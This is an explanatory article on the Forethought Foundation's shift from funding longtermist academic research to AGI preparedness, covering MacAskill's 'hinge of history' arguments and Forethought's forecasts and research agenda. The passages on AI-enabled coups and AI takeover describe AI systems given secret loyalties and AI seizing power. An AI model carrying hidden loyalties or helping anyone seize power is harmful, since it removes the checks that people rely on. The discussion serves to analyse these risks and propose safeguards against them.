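# Forethought's move from global priorities research to AGI preparedness

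## The original foundation and its academic programme, 2018 to 2023

The philosopher William MacAskill set up the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a small British project, in 2018 to fund and promote academic work on how to do the most good. In mid-2024, after the foundation's programmes had ended, a new team began building a research group on its legal and administrative base. The new group, called Forethought, launched publicly in March 2025. It studies how society should prepare for a rapid transition to advanced AI, which was only a small part of the old foundation's work.

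The Forethought Foundation came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and many others in it had come to accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the main one. The usual argument is that if civilisation lasts, far more people will live in the future than are alive now, so a small change in their prospects could outweigh a large change in ours. Global priorities research covers whether that argument works and what anyone should do about it. The field is the academic study, mostly in philosophy and economics, of how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible.

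Two AI terms matter more to the later group than to the foundation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI can do the work of AI researchers. A funder who expects an intelligence explosion within ten years has good reason to spend differently from one who expects AI to improve gradually over a century. In 2018, MacAskill's foundation spent as a funder expecting gradual improvement would.

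### A sister body for an Oxford institute

William MacAskill announced the foundation in December 2018. The *Press* page of his website gives 2016 as the founding year, but the *Forethought Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, gives 2018. The later date fits a first fellowship advert posted in November 2018.

The foundation planned to divide the work with the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre for philosophy, economics and psychology that opened at the University of Oxford in the same year and closed in July 2025. The institute later described its purpose as working on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and trying to get other academics to take them up. It did its own research and brought scholars to Oxford to take part, while the foundation was to support people who worked elsewhere. The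 foundation also offered the institute practical help, such as saving its staff time, improving the experience of visitors and advising on strategy.

Under the foundation's research brief, MacAskill invited both defences and criticisms of the claim that the very long-term effects of our actions should be our main concern. He also invited work on what the claim would imply for decisions today, and work that mattered for the distant future but was not about longtermism.

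The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity MacAskill had co-founded in 2012, incubated the foundation, which was meant to become an independent British charity in 2019 but never did. In *Ask Me Anything* (2019), a question-and-answer session that August, MacAskill described it as legally part of the Centre and independent of the university. Luisa Rodriguez, in *The Forethought Foundation is hiring* (2021), still called it a project of the Centre. The parent charity then changed its name to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), and the Centre continued as one of its many projects. In November 2023 the parent's trustees decided to turn all of its projects into separate organisations. The Forethought Foundation's *Research and Executive Assistant* advert, from early 2024, included a plan to spin out.

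The foundation therefore had no accounts of its own, which makes its history harder to reconstruct. It appeared only as a line in the accounts of a charity that also housed a careers service, several grantmaking funds and a conference venue in a country house. MacAskill sat on the charity's board until September 2023 while also directing the foundation.

### The fellowships

The Forethought Foundation's main programme was the Global Priorities Fellowship. A November 2018 advert on a philosophy jobs site offered five places to master's and doctoral students anywhere in the world. Applicants needed no earlier experience of global priorities research. Fellows would receive £5,000 a year, renewable until they finished their degree, along with an annual workshop in Oxford and sessions with a productivity coach.

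A stipend of that size would only supplement a student's income. The more valuable benefit was the chance to apply for full doctoral funding, which the foundation opened only to fellows and described as having "a good chance" of success. The foundation also planned major research grants, though no round was open at the launch. MacAskill expected to fund them by making recommendations directly to large donors.

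Fourteen of the first fellows returned for a second year, according to the Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* page for 2019. Ten were in economics or related subjects and four in philosophy. Some were working directly on longtermist questions. Hayden Wilkinson was asking whether longtermism can be justified in an infinite universe, where an action may have endless effects and we are clueless about nearly all of them. Tyler John was defending future generations' right to vote. Philip Trammell, also a research fellow at the foundation, was studying charitable trusts that would grow for hundreds of years before paying anything out.

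The 2022 cohort was much larger and more varied. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* page for that year has 37 short biographies. Karri Heikkinen worked on longtermism and population ethics, and Maximilian Maier on the psychology of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Others had interests far from the foundation's central question, such as how personnel policies affect efficiency in government, the philosophy of psychiatry, the design of clinical trials, and earthquake and tsunami risk. The foundation may have been backing promising people in the hope that their interests would shift, or there may not have been 37 good graduate students already working on its subject. Both explanations fit an advert that encouraged newcomers to apply.

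After that, the Global Priorities Institute merged the fellowship with its own early-career programme. The combined programme was a four-week summer visit to Oxford, in which each participant developed a research proposal under a supervisor. The foundation continued to provide the £5,000. The institute then skipped 2024, mainly because the programme took up so much of its researchers' time. It had also found that the few strongest participants were far more valuable to the field than the average one, so it could run the programme less often and select more strictly with little loss. This finding is some evidence against the broad intake of 2022, though it comes from a shorter and more intensive programme.

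### Why fund graduate students

In 2018 few academics worked on these questions, and most who did were close to effective altruism. The programme's design reflects a theory that if arguments about the long-term future passed peer review in leading journals, scholars outside the movement would have to answer them and would expose the weak ones. Governments and large donors might in time take the surviving arguments more seriously than if they came from a campaign group.

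The second part of the theory was to support graduate students, who are cheap to fund and have their whole careers ahead of them. Some of the fellows would become lecturers and then professors, who would supervise students of their own, review papers and help decide which topics were respectable. A successful field would need more researchers than the movement could ever employ, so most of its work would eventually happen at universities with no connection to Oxford.

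An economics doctorate commonly takes six years, so a student who began in 2019 would be looking for a first academic job around 2025 and would have little influence on the discipline until well into the 2030s. In 2018 that delay did not seem like a serious problem, especially to MacAskill, who doubted at the time that the present was an unusually important moment in history.

Several fellows appear in the institute's list of publications. Wilkinson, who later joined its staff, published *In Defence of Fanaticism* in the journal *Ethics* in 2022, on whether a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain but modest one. John and MacAskill wrote a working paper on longtermist political institutions in 2020. Petra Kosonen, another of the 2019 fellows, wrote one on tiny probabilities and the value of the far future, and Leora Urim Sung, from the 2022 cohort, published on time bias and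 altruism in *Mind* in 2024. *Ethics* and *Mind* are among the most selective journals in philosophy, so the hope of academic respectability had some basis.

The effect of the stipends is harder to judge. Wilkinson was already working on these problems as a doctoral student when the foundation chose him, and many of the fellows were at Princeton, Harvard, MIT or Oxford, where an extra £5,000 was unlikely to affect whether they wrote a thesis. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, but there is no sign that the foundation did this.

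### Staff, research and a bestselling author's book

The launch team had four members: MacAskill as director, Laura Pomarius as assistant director, Aron Vallinder as research fellow in philosophy and Trammell as research fellow in economics. By March 2021 Rodriguez was advertising for a chief of staff, an executive assistant for MacAskill and possibly more research fellows. The new fellows would help set the research agenda and could write for academics or a wider audience. Two of the three roles were largely meant to support MacAskill's own work.

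Much of that work went into a book. In 2019 MacAskill called a general-audience book on longtermism his main project, and he planned to do background research that year and write the book the next. He wanted it to do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animal welfare. *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, and the foundation later described its recent work as writing and promoting the book. Also in 2022, Vallinder, MacAskill and the philosopher Teruji Thomas wrote a technical report on a framework that the book uses. The framework judges a possible change to the world by how significant it is, how long it would last and how far it depends on what people do now.

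The foundation's staff produced other research, including a long essay Rodriguez published in December 2020 on how likely a collapse of civilisation is to lead directly to human extinction. In January 2023 Trammell invited applications for a summer course on economic theory and global prioritisation, which continued the effort to recruit young economists in a different form.

Forethought's launch announcement was almost exclusively about academic research. In the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023*, the trustees of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) expanded its official purpose to include developing and promoting effective altruism and longtermism, in the media as well as in universities. They did not mention the fellowships. The achievements they picked out for the year were publicity for the book's paperback and its new translations in Sweden, Germany,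 Spain and Finland, introductions between public figures and journalists, and some research on AI governance.

### Money

At the launch, MacAskill wanted to raise £1.5 million for 2019 and 2020 and already had £450,000. He expected to spend between £1.12 million and £1.47 million over the two years. More than half of that, £650,000 to £1 million, would go on fellowships, scholarships and small grants. Staff and contractors would cost £300,000, and offices, travel and other expenses £170,000.

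The Forethought Foundation spent £1,733,458 in the year to June 2023, more than MacAskill had budgeted for its first two years together, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. The Forethought Foundation had started the year £100,741 in deficit and received £1,542,469 in income. Without a transfer of £1,316,240 from its parent charity, it would have ended the year about £292,000 in deficit. Its spending fell by about two thirds the following year, to £599,532.

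In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, recommended a grant of £278,488 (about $349,000) to the foundation to promote academic research on global priorities, "especially across the long-run future". The grant equalled about a sixth of the foundation's spending in the year to June 2023. Open Philanthropy filed it under global catastrophic risks and gave no breakdown of how the foundation would use it.

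Public information is not enough to calculate what the academic programme cost per scholar, the sort of figure effective altruists normally ask of a charity. The parent charity reported a single spending total for the foundation, which does not separate stipends from salaries or from the cost of publicising a book. The number of fellows who won full doctoral funding is not public, and neither is the size of any major research grant.

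### How much of the work concerned AI

AI featured very little in the academic programme at first. The 2018 advert's five sample questions for philosophers were about the moral theories that support concern for the distant future, the badness of extinction, the value of humanity's continuation, moral convergence and decision theory. None was about AI, and none of the fourteen returning fellows of 2019 listed it as an interest.

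In the 2019 session, MacAskill said he expected AI progress to be gradual, future systems to be narrow rather than general, and new technologies to be safe by default because the people who build them do not want to die. He acknowledged that AI might be an exception and thought that possibility worth guarding against.

By 2022 six of the 37 fellows had interests that touched on AI or automation. They included Jen Semler, who studied whether machines can be moral agents, and Nicholas Emery-Xu, who studied how machine learning affects growth and the risks of technological races. The count is generous, because it also includes an economist who used AI to choose investment portfolios. The shift came later still at the Global Priorities Institute. Only two of the dated publications it lists under AI or digital minds appeared before 2024, although academic publishing is slow and some of the research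 is older than its publication date.

The foundation itself turned to AI a little sooner. The trustees described its AI governance research in the year to June 2023 as being on "new topics", and they put AI first in their objectives for the following year.

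## Why the focus changed, and the launch of a new group, 2024 to March 2025

The Forethought Foundation funded slow academic work, which suited MacAskill's view at the time that the present was probably not an exceptionally important moment in history. By March 2025 he expected AI to make the next five to ten years unusually important and was helping to launch a group to prepare for them.

### The case against a special century

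MacAskill set out his earlier view in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which he posted on the EA Forum on 3 September 2019. In 2025 he told an interviewer that he had written it in 2017, but this appears to be a slip, since a footnote in his academic version of the argument also gives September 2019.

He was responding to other longtermists, many of whom, it seemed to him, believed there was more than a 30% chance that this is the most influential century ever. Two scenarios supported that belief. In one, someone builds superintelligent AI this century, and either the AI or whoever controls it permanently determines civilisation's values. In the other, humanity has recently become able to destroy itself and will be much safer once it has learned to avoid doing so.

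MacAskill defined the most influential time as the time when a longtermist would most want an extra unit of resources spent directly on doing good rather than invested. Under this definition, people who do not know what to do have little influence, however much is at stake. MacAskill calculated in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that money earning 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a longtermist who expects a more influential century to come has a strong reason to save for it.

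The argument from base rates estimates the chance that ours is the most influential century before considering any evidence about it. If civilisation will last a million centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most influential, that chance is one in a million. MacAskill allowed that the most influential century might fall in the first tenth of that history, which raises the chance to one in 100,000.

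Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments about AI and extinction were informal, concerned events that had not happened, and had attracted few critics from outside the movement. MacAskill could not see why they deserved thousands of times more weight than a good trial.

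MacAskill reached a similar result another way. If people in just one of the past hundred centuries had strong-seeming evidence that they were living at the decisive time, then such evidence turns up about 1% of the time when the claim is false. Finding it therefore multiplies the odds by at most 100, raising them from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. He thought one century in a hundred was a cautious figure, because people could have made a good case during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution or the world wars.

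The conclusion also struck MacAskill as suspicious, not just improbable. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has about a 1 in 10^68 chance of appearing, but a pack found in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect their own reasoning. He thought there were good grounds for suspicion because current events are vivid, campaigners against extinction would like others to believe the risk is high, and people have a poor record of judging new technologies, having once feared trains and bicycles.

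He also argued that a longtermist in 1600, who would have known nothing of population ethics or expected value, would have done better to leave money to us than to try to shape the distant future. Because our knowledge is still growing, he said, we should probably leave money to our descendants too.

MacAskill did accept that the present is unusual, because humanity is early in its history, lives on one planet and has an unusually fast-growing economy. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he raised his estimate to between 0.1% and 1% because of such facts, but called this range "very made-up and very unstable". He thought this view might favour saving, building a movement, and research in social science and moral and political philosophy. The Forethought Foundation was already funding much of that research.

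### Objections, and the question of growth

Some of MacAskill's critics thought he had started from the wrong probability. He discussed their replies in an interview with Robert Wiblin, which Wiblin and Harris published as *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020). The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a rule that gives more weight to early centuries, and by MacAskill's account it put the chance that this century is the most influential at about 5%. MacAskill objected that the same rule would make it very likely that the most influential time was already past. The researcher Carl Shulman had pointed out that each century brings some risk of extinction or of a permanent settlement of values, so people in later centuries are more likely to find everything already decided. Wiblin expected to end up nearer 10% than 1%.

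MacAskill's scepticism also rested on his expectations about growth. In the interview he described two great accelerations in growth, after the invention of agriculture and during the industrial revolution. He put the chance of another this century at about 10%, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it was certainly above 10%. MacAskill thought technological progress was slowing as the easy inventions ran out. He also doubted that growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets bigger, partly because that pattern would have predicted infinite growth by 1960.

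MacAskill had also cut his estimate of existential risk this century from 20% to 1%. The higher number came largely from Ord, and MacAskill had accepted it on trust until he began working through the question for his book. He thought it would be "very bad" for effective altruism to stake everything on AI arriving soon, which he considered quite unlikely.

Yet growth was also the consideration MacAskill found hardest to answer. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the world economy would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth near the present rate must therefore be brief by the standards of a long future, and a period of rapid invention is more likely than a quiet one to include the invention that matters most. He replied that this argument applies to a period of perhaps thousands of years, not specifically to our own lifetimes, and that rapid change makes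 long-term plans harder to carry out. His reply is much weaker if AI could compress a century of progress into a few years, because those years would then stand out from the centuries on either side.

### The reasons he gave in 2025

MacAskill explained the change in a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he had co-founded. He was now working on what he called AGI preparedness, and wanted to find challenges in a rapid transition to advanced AI that were about as important as an AI takeover but had received much less attention.

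His main reason was the speed of AI progress. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed soon after by an intelligence explosion. AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability they would need to speed up their own development. Their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms were both growing very quickly.

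He also gave a specific reason to treat the next five to ten years as special. AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and investment can make that jump only once, so progress towards AGI should be unusually fast while the jump lasts. This answers the base-rate argument better than a general sense that times are exciting, because it identifies a measurable difference between that decade and others. It does not show that AGI will arrive in that decade, or that anyone will know how to make the outcome better.

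The next reason was about forecasting. MacAskill contrasted the "outside view", forecasting that broad historical trends will continue, with the "inside view", forecasting from a detailed understanding of the case at hand. On an outside view, a world-changing pandemic would have seemed unlikely in early 2020, but anyone who took the exponential growth in infections seriously could see it coming. MacAskill said he had been comparing the two since writing his article, and that the inside view had "consistently had the right answer", especially as practised by certain people in and around effective altruism. His examples were the pandemic, the timing of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some of those forecasters had also bet on their predictions and made far more than the market return.

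If he is right, a premise he relied on in 2019 is doubtful. He had argued that people should distrust their sense of living at a decisive time because they had no good record of reasoning about such things. A good record would be a reason to trust them more.

The test was loose, though, and MacAskill said he wished he had done it more formally. He did not describe a list of predictions fixed in advance or a count of failures. Without those, it is easy to remember the forecasters who were right about the pandemic and forget the ones who were wrong about something else. All four examples also concern trends that anyone could check within months or years. They are decent evidence that detailed forecasts of AI progress deserve attention, but much weaker evidence that the same people can judge what will matter in a thousand years.

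MacAskill also volunteered that superforecasters, the people with the best measured records at predicting world events, tended to reason from the outside view and did not share many of his conclusions. So in 2025 he was trusting a track record he had assessed informally over one that others had scored. That could still be reasonable, because skill at forecasting ordinary political and economic questions may not carry over to a technology with no close precedent.

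He also pointed to the influence of early thinking about AI risk. In 2012 and 2013 he had attended seminars for *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI more capable than humans. He found them frustrating and thought the ideas were too speculative to have much effect. The book came out in 2014, and he later concluded that the work had been enormously influential, which suggested that early work on other neglected AI problems might be too.

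This is one success chosen in hindsight, and an unknown number of other speculative research projects went nowhere. It is also evidence of influence rather than accuracy. In a 2020 recording by Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill complained that *Superintelligence* had only four pages on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and was out of date at about the time it was published. The example supports the view that early work can shape a debate, whether or not its details hold up.

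His last reason explains why he in particular chose this work over technical alignment research. He thought a background in ethics and philosophy helped with the new questions, which were broad and confusing.

None of these reasons refutes the base-rate argument that a claim to live at the most influential time ever needs extraordinary evidence. MacAskill did not give a new probability for that claim when he explained the change, but he did not need one to justify changing his work. Even in 2019, he thought a 0.1% chance might warrant spending heavily on the present, given how much would be at stake.

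### From forum posts to a research group

The change took about two years. In 2023, MacAskill wrote in *William_MacAskill's Quick takes*, a series of short EA Forum posts, that he would spend the following year on global priorities research, "especially in light of the astonishing (and terrifying) developments in AI". Later that year he left the board of the foundation's parent charity. He had stayed out of much of its business since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

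When he left the board, he described research into "trajectory changes", ways to improve the lives of future generations other than by preventing extinction and similar disasters. He was particularly interested in problems that would remain even if researchers solved alignment, such as whether AI systems can be sentient. He was also trying to work out how likely an intelligence explosion was in the next decade. He had not yet committed to any of this. His other options included a podcast, a book on effective giving and a book on evidence-based living, and he hoped to choose by the end of the year.

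By early 2024 MacAskill had chosen a focus, at least for the next six months. In another of the short posts, he argued that AI might soon produce centuries' worth of progress in months or years, and that governments and companies would then have to make many decisions that would be hard to reverse. He called these "Grand Challenges", and they included what rights to give digital beings, who should control an automated military and how to share out resources in space. For comparison, he asked readers to imagine a thousand years of European inventions and ideas arriving within a few years in the eleventh century.

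He argued for this work using the usual criteria of effective altruism. He thought the governance of explosive growth was about as important as alignment and not much harder to make progress on, but had far fewer people working on it, so an extra researcher would probably do more good there. His claim about tractability is the weakest part of the argument, because he gave little support for it and admitted in the same post that it was hard to say what good research in the area would look like.

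The case does not depend on high confidence in an intelligence explosion. One reader, who doubted that AI threatened human survival, saw about a 3% chance that a hundred years' progress would happen within 15 years at some point in the next 50 years, but was still glad that MacAskill was looking into it.

MacAskill planned to spend 80% of his time on these questions and 20% on supporting effective altruism. His priority was how societies could keep making good decisions during such a period, since that would help with every other challenge. He was hiring an assistant for the work, which he said might lead to a research institute. He credited others with raising similar issues earlier, including Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and the researcher Lukas Finnveden.

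The new group grew out of many shared documents and a series of seminars. Its team began work in mid-2024, around the time MacAskill's six months of exploration were due to end.

### The March 2025 launch

Forethought launched publicly on 11 March 2025, the same day it published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the paper that sets out its main concerns. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the group was called the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy.

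The new group's four founders were MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Dalton had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, the effective altruism movement's central charity. Davidson had written about AI timelines and AI-driven economic growth at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. None of the four had come to the project through the old fellowship programme.

In their launch announcement, the founders wrote that AI systems might be doing most AI research within a few years. The dates they thought most likely ranged from two to eight years ahead, roughly 2027 to 2033. A student who began a six-year economics doctorate in 2025 would finish around 2031, well into that period, so funding more students would have been a slow way to prepare. The founders did not give this as a reason for ending the fellowships.

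The founders proposed two approaches to the subject. One was to prepare for an intelligence explosion by studying the decisions it would force on people, including how to prevent dictatorship and how to govern new weapons. The other was to ask what a very good future would look like and how to reach it. Most longtermist work had focused on avoiding catastrophe, and the founders thought that reaching a future close to the best possible one might matter even more. The second approach continued MacAskill's 2023 interest in trajectory changes. The founders said they were not confident that these were the best ways to divide up the subject.

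They modelled the new group on Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, where Davidson had worked. Both had studied very large questions with a small group of researchers. The institute closed in April 2024, and by the time of the launch Open Philanthropy had merged the team into another part of its research staff.

Forethought planned to stay small and hire from the few people with the best records on hard questions about the future of AI. Senior researchers would choose their own topics and publish freely, without having to defend an institutional position. The group wanted to reach specialists in think tanks, AI companies and governments, and expected to do so through its website and preprints.

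This reversed much of the old foundation's strategy of funding dozens of students and winning over academics through leading journals. Forethought would rely on a few senior researchers and publish something new every few days in its first weeks. Speed is valuable if the founders' forecast is right, but it means forgoing journal review. Although slow, that review forces authors to answer people who do not share their assumptions. MacAskill had complained in 2019 that too few outsiders had examined the arguments about AI.

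### A new organisation with an old name

A member of the new team told a reader that the Forethought Foundation had, in most relevant senses, stopped operating. It had wound down its fellowships and its public presence. The people at Forethought saw themselves as a new team with a new project, and the continuity was mainly legal and administrative. They had built on the existing organisation because that made it easier to get started. They kept the name after considering about 500 others and finding none they liked better, and they apologised for the confusion.

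Forethought is better described as a new organisation than as a relaunch of the old one, because it has different staff, work and readers, and kept none of the programmes that had defined the foundation. There is more continuity in its ideas, since MacAskill was involved in both organisations and had begun moving towards AI governance while he still directed the foundation.

The old foundation's academic setting was disappearing at around the same time. By his own account, MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024. The Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025, four months after Forethought's launch. With that closure, Oxford had lost both of the research centres most closely associated with longtermism within 15 months. The founders did not cite any of these events as a reason for starting Forethought, and the timing alone does not show that one led to another.

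## What the new group has argued, and the objections

On its launch day Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse. They argued that an intelligence explosion would raise many problems besides alignment, and that people would have to start on some of them before AI could help. They were disagreeing with a common view among people who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on alignment because humanity permanently loses control if developers fail at it, and aligned AI can solve everything else if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their case with a forecast of how fast technology would change.

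### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measured AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same thinking. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available to run models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers of the same ability to grow 25-fold each year. That is an increase of 2,400% a year, about 600 times the 4% growth in the supply of human researchers.

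Fast growth from a tiny base changes little at first, so the forecast also depends on when AI matches the combined research effort of humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this within two decades and thought it fairly likely within years. The length of the machine-learning tasks that the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, models would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledged that such tests use self-contained problems with quick feedback, which real research often lacks.

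To work out how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take, they used a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. When research effort grows at 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

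Progress ten times as fast means growth of 12.5% a year. Reaching that speed at once takes a jump in research effort of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold. Because ideas get harder to find, staying there for ten years requires effort to grow a further 40% each year, or about 29-fold over the decade. Altogether, research effort grows roughly 620-fold, a little less than doubling every year.

In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own development. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their model, that growth produces as much progress as more than 300 years would at today's rate.

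Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raised the requirement to 10,000-fold. That is reasonable within their model, since the requirement comes to about 7,000-fold if physical inputs account for 30% of research and do not grow at all. But in this version of the model, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If some experiments have to follow one another at a fixed speed, extra thinking will not help much.

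They replied that AI could design much better experiments, replace some with simulations and reuse old data. They also pointed out that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. The second point defends the forecast but somewhat weakens the rest of the paper, because a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce new weapons or industry in space.

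In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse included a harder test, which they credited to Philip Trammell, an economist and former research fellow at the old foundation. The test assumes that useful parallel tasks run out, so progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises annual technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6%. This is still more than ten times as fast, but the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They conceded that on these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear".

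They also overstated their safety margin in one passage, which gives the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, while their table gives ten million-fold. The correct figure exceeds the 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of a thousand, not a million. They judged that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, and that still seems a fair reading of their model. But the result is weaker than the large numbers make it seem, because it depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments.

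### Would AI speed up its own development?

Progress could be faster still if AI improved the software that AI runs on. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate after AI took over AI research, even with no new chips.

Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on a number called r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so progress continues at a steady pace. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.78 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 11% less time. If r is 0.8, each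 doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and about 19% more time, so progress slows after an initial burst.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. One objection is that this range includes values on both sides of 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates. If r is distributed log-uniformly over the range, the chance that it is above 1 is about 58%. MacAskill and Moorhouse also put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. The estimates of r may also be too high, because computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the past data, and some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

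Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten at about 20%, so they did not claim that a very large explosion was the most likely result. Forethought's wider agenda can also fall back on the conservative forecast, which does not require this kind of acceleration.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected more generally to the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate and soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argued that its defenders had not justified their assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. Huge increases in computing power have also tended to bring much smaller gains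 in what computers can do. He thought such an extraordinary claim needed far better evidence, the same standard MacAskill had applied in 2019 to claims about the most influential century.

Forethought has answered part of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find, with the strength of this effect estimated from economic history, and their conservative scenario leaves out self-improvement. Thorstad complained about replies of this kind in an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, discussing how defenders retreat to weaker versions of the singularity hypothesis when challenged. That complaint matters little for Forethought, since most of its agenda needs only the weaker version. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is more damaging because it applies to both the stronger and weaker versions.

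### Which problems can wait

To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a one-day deadline would have led to a much riskier course. Human thought, elections and treaty negotiations mostly cannot speed up the way technology can.

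They kept MacAskill's name for the resulting problems, "grand challenges", and gave it a definition. A development counts as one if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between immediate extinction and the best outcome people could achieve. Their list includes:

- a takeover by AI, or by a small group of people who control it
- new weapons, including engineered diseases, drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals
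- technologies that let a regime fix its values in place indefinitely
- the moral and legal status of AI systems
- the ownership of resources in space
- competition that rewards recklessness
- damage to people's ability to reason together
- failure to share or make use of enormous new wealth

Some of these problems have no familiar solution. If AI systems deserve political representation, for example, giving each copy a vote would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest. A country with a short technological lead could also gain lasting dominance without attacking anyone, by being the first to reach resources in space far greater than Earth's.

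MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that many problems should wait for better AI. For example, there is little point in spending heavily on a manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They argued that work should start now if a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the opportunity to deal with it will close before then. They put coups in the first group. They put space law in the second because they expected major new agreements by around 2027, and the last important treaty had survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They also favoured work that would bring useful AI advice to decision-makers sooner.

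The United States and China have reason to agree to share power early, while neither knows who will lead. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make such a deal or keep an earlier one. The proposal therefore needs some way to bind the winner, which the authors hoped AI might help provide.

### Coups and better futures

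Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines one of the urgent problems. Someone seizing power today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that surpassed top experts in military and strategic skills could remove that check, even in an established democracy. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and leaders of advanced AI projects. They might make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on, or keep the most powerful capabilities for their own use.

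Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises the safeguards, which are fairly conventional. AI companies should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the best systems. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee advanced projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Wider access makes it harder to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists, so someone must still decide which capabilities to share with whom.

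In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and related subjects, one commenter argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If so, preventing coups would also reduce the risk that alignment researchers worry about most.

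MacAskill (2025) turned to the longer term in *Better Futures*, a series of essays. It approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance that we survive and F is how good the future is if we do. F is 0 for a future no better than extinction and 1 for roughly the best future possible.

If the chance of survival (S) is 80% and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of what it could (F), the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10, but making every surviving future close to the best possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. This does not make an hour spent on F 36 times as useful, since nobody knows how to achieve so large an improvement. Raising either number by a tenth, S from 80% to 88% or F from 10% to 11%, adds the same amount.

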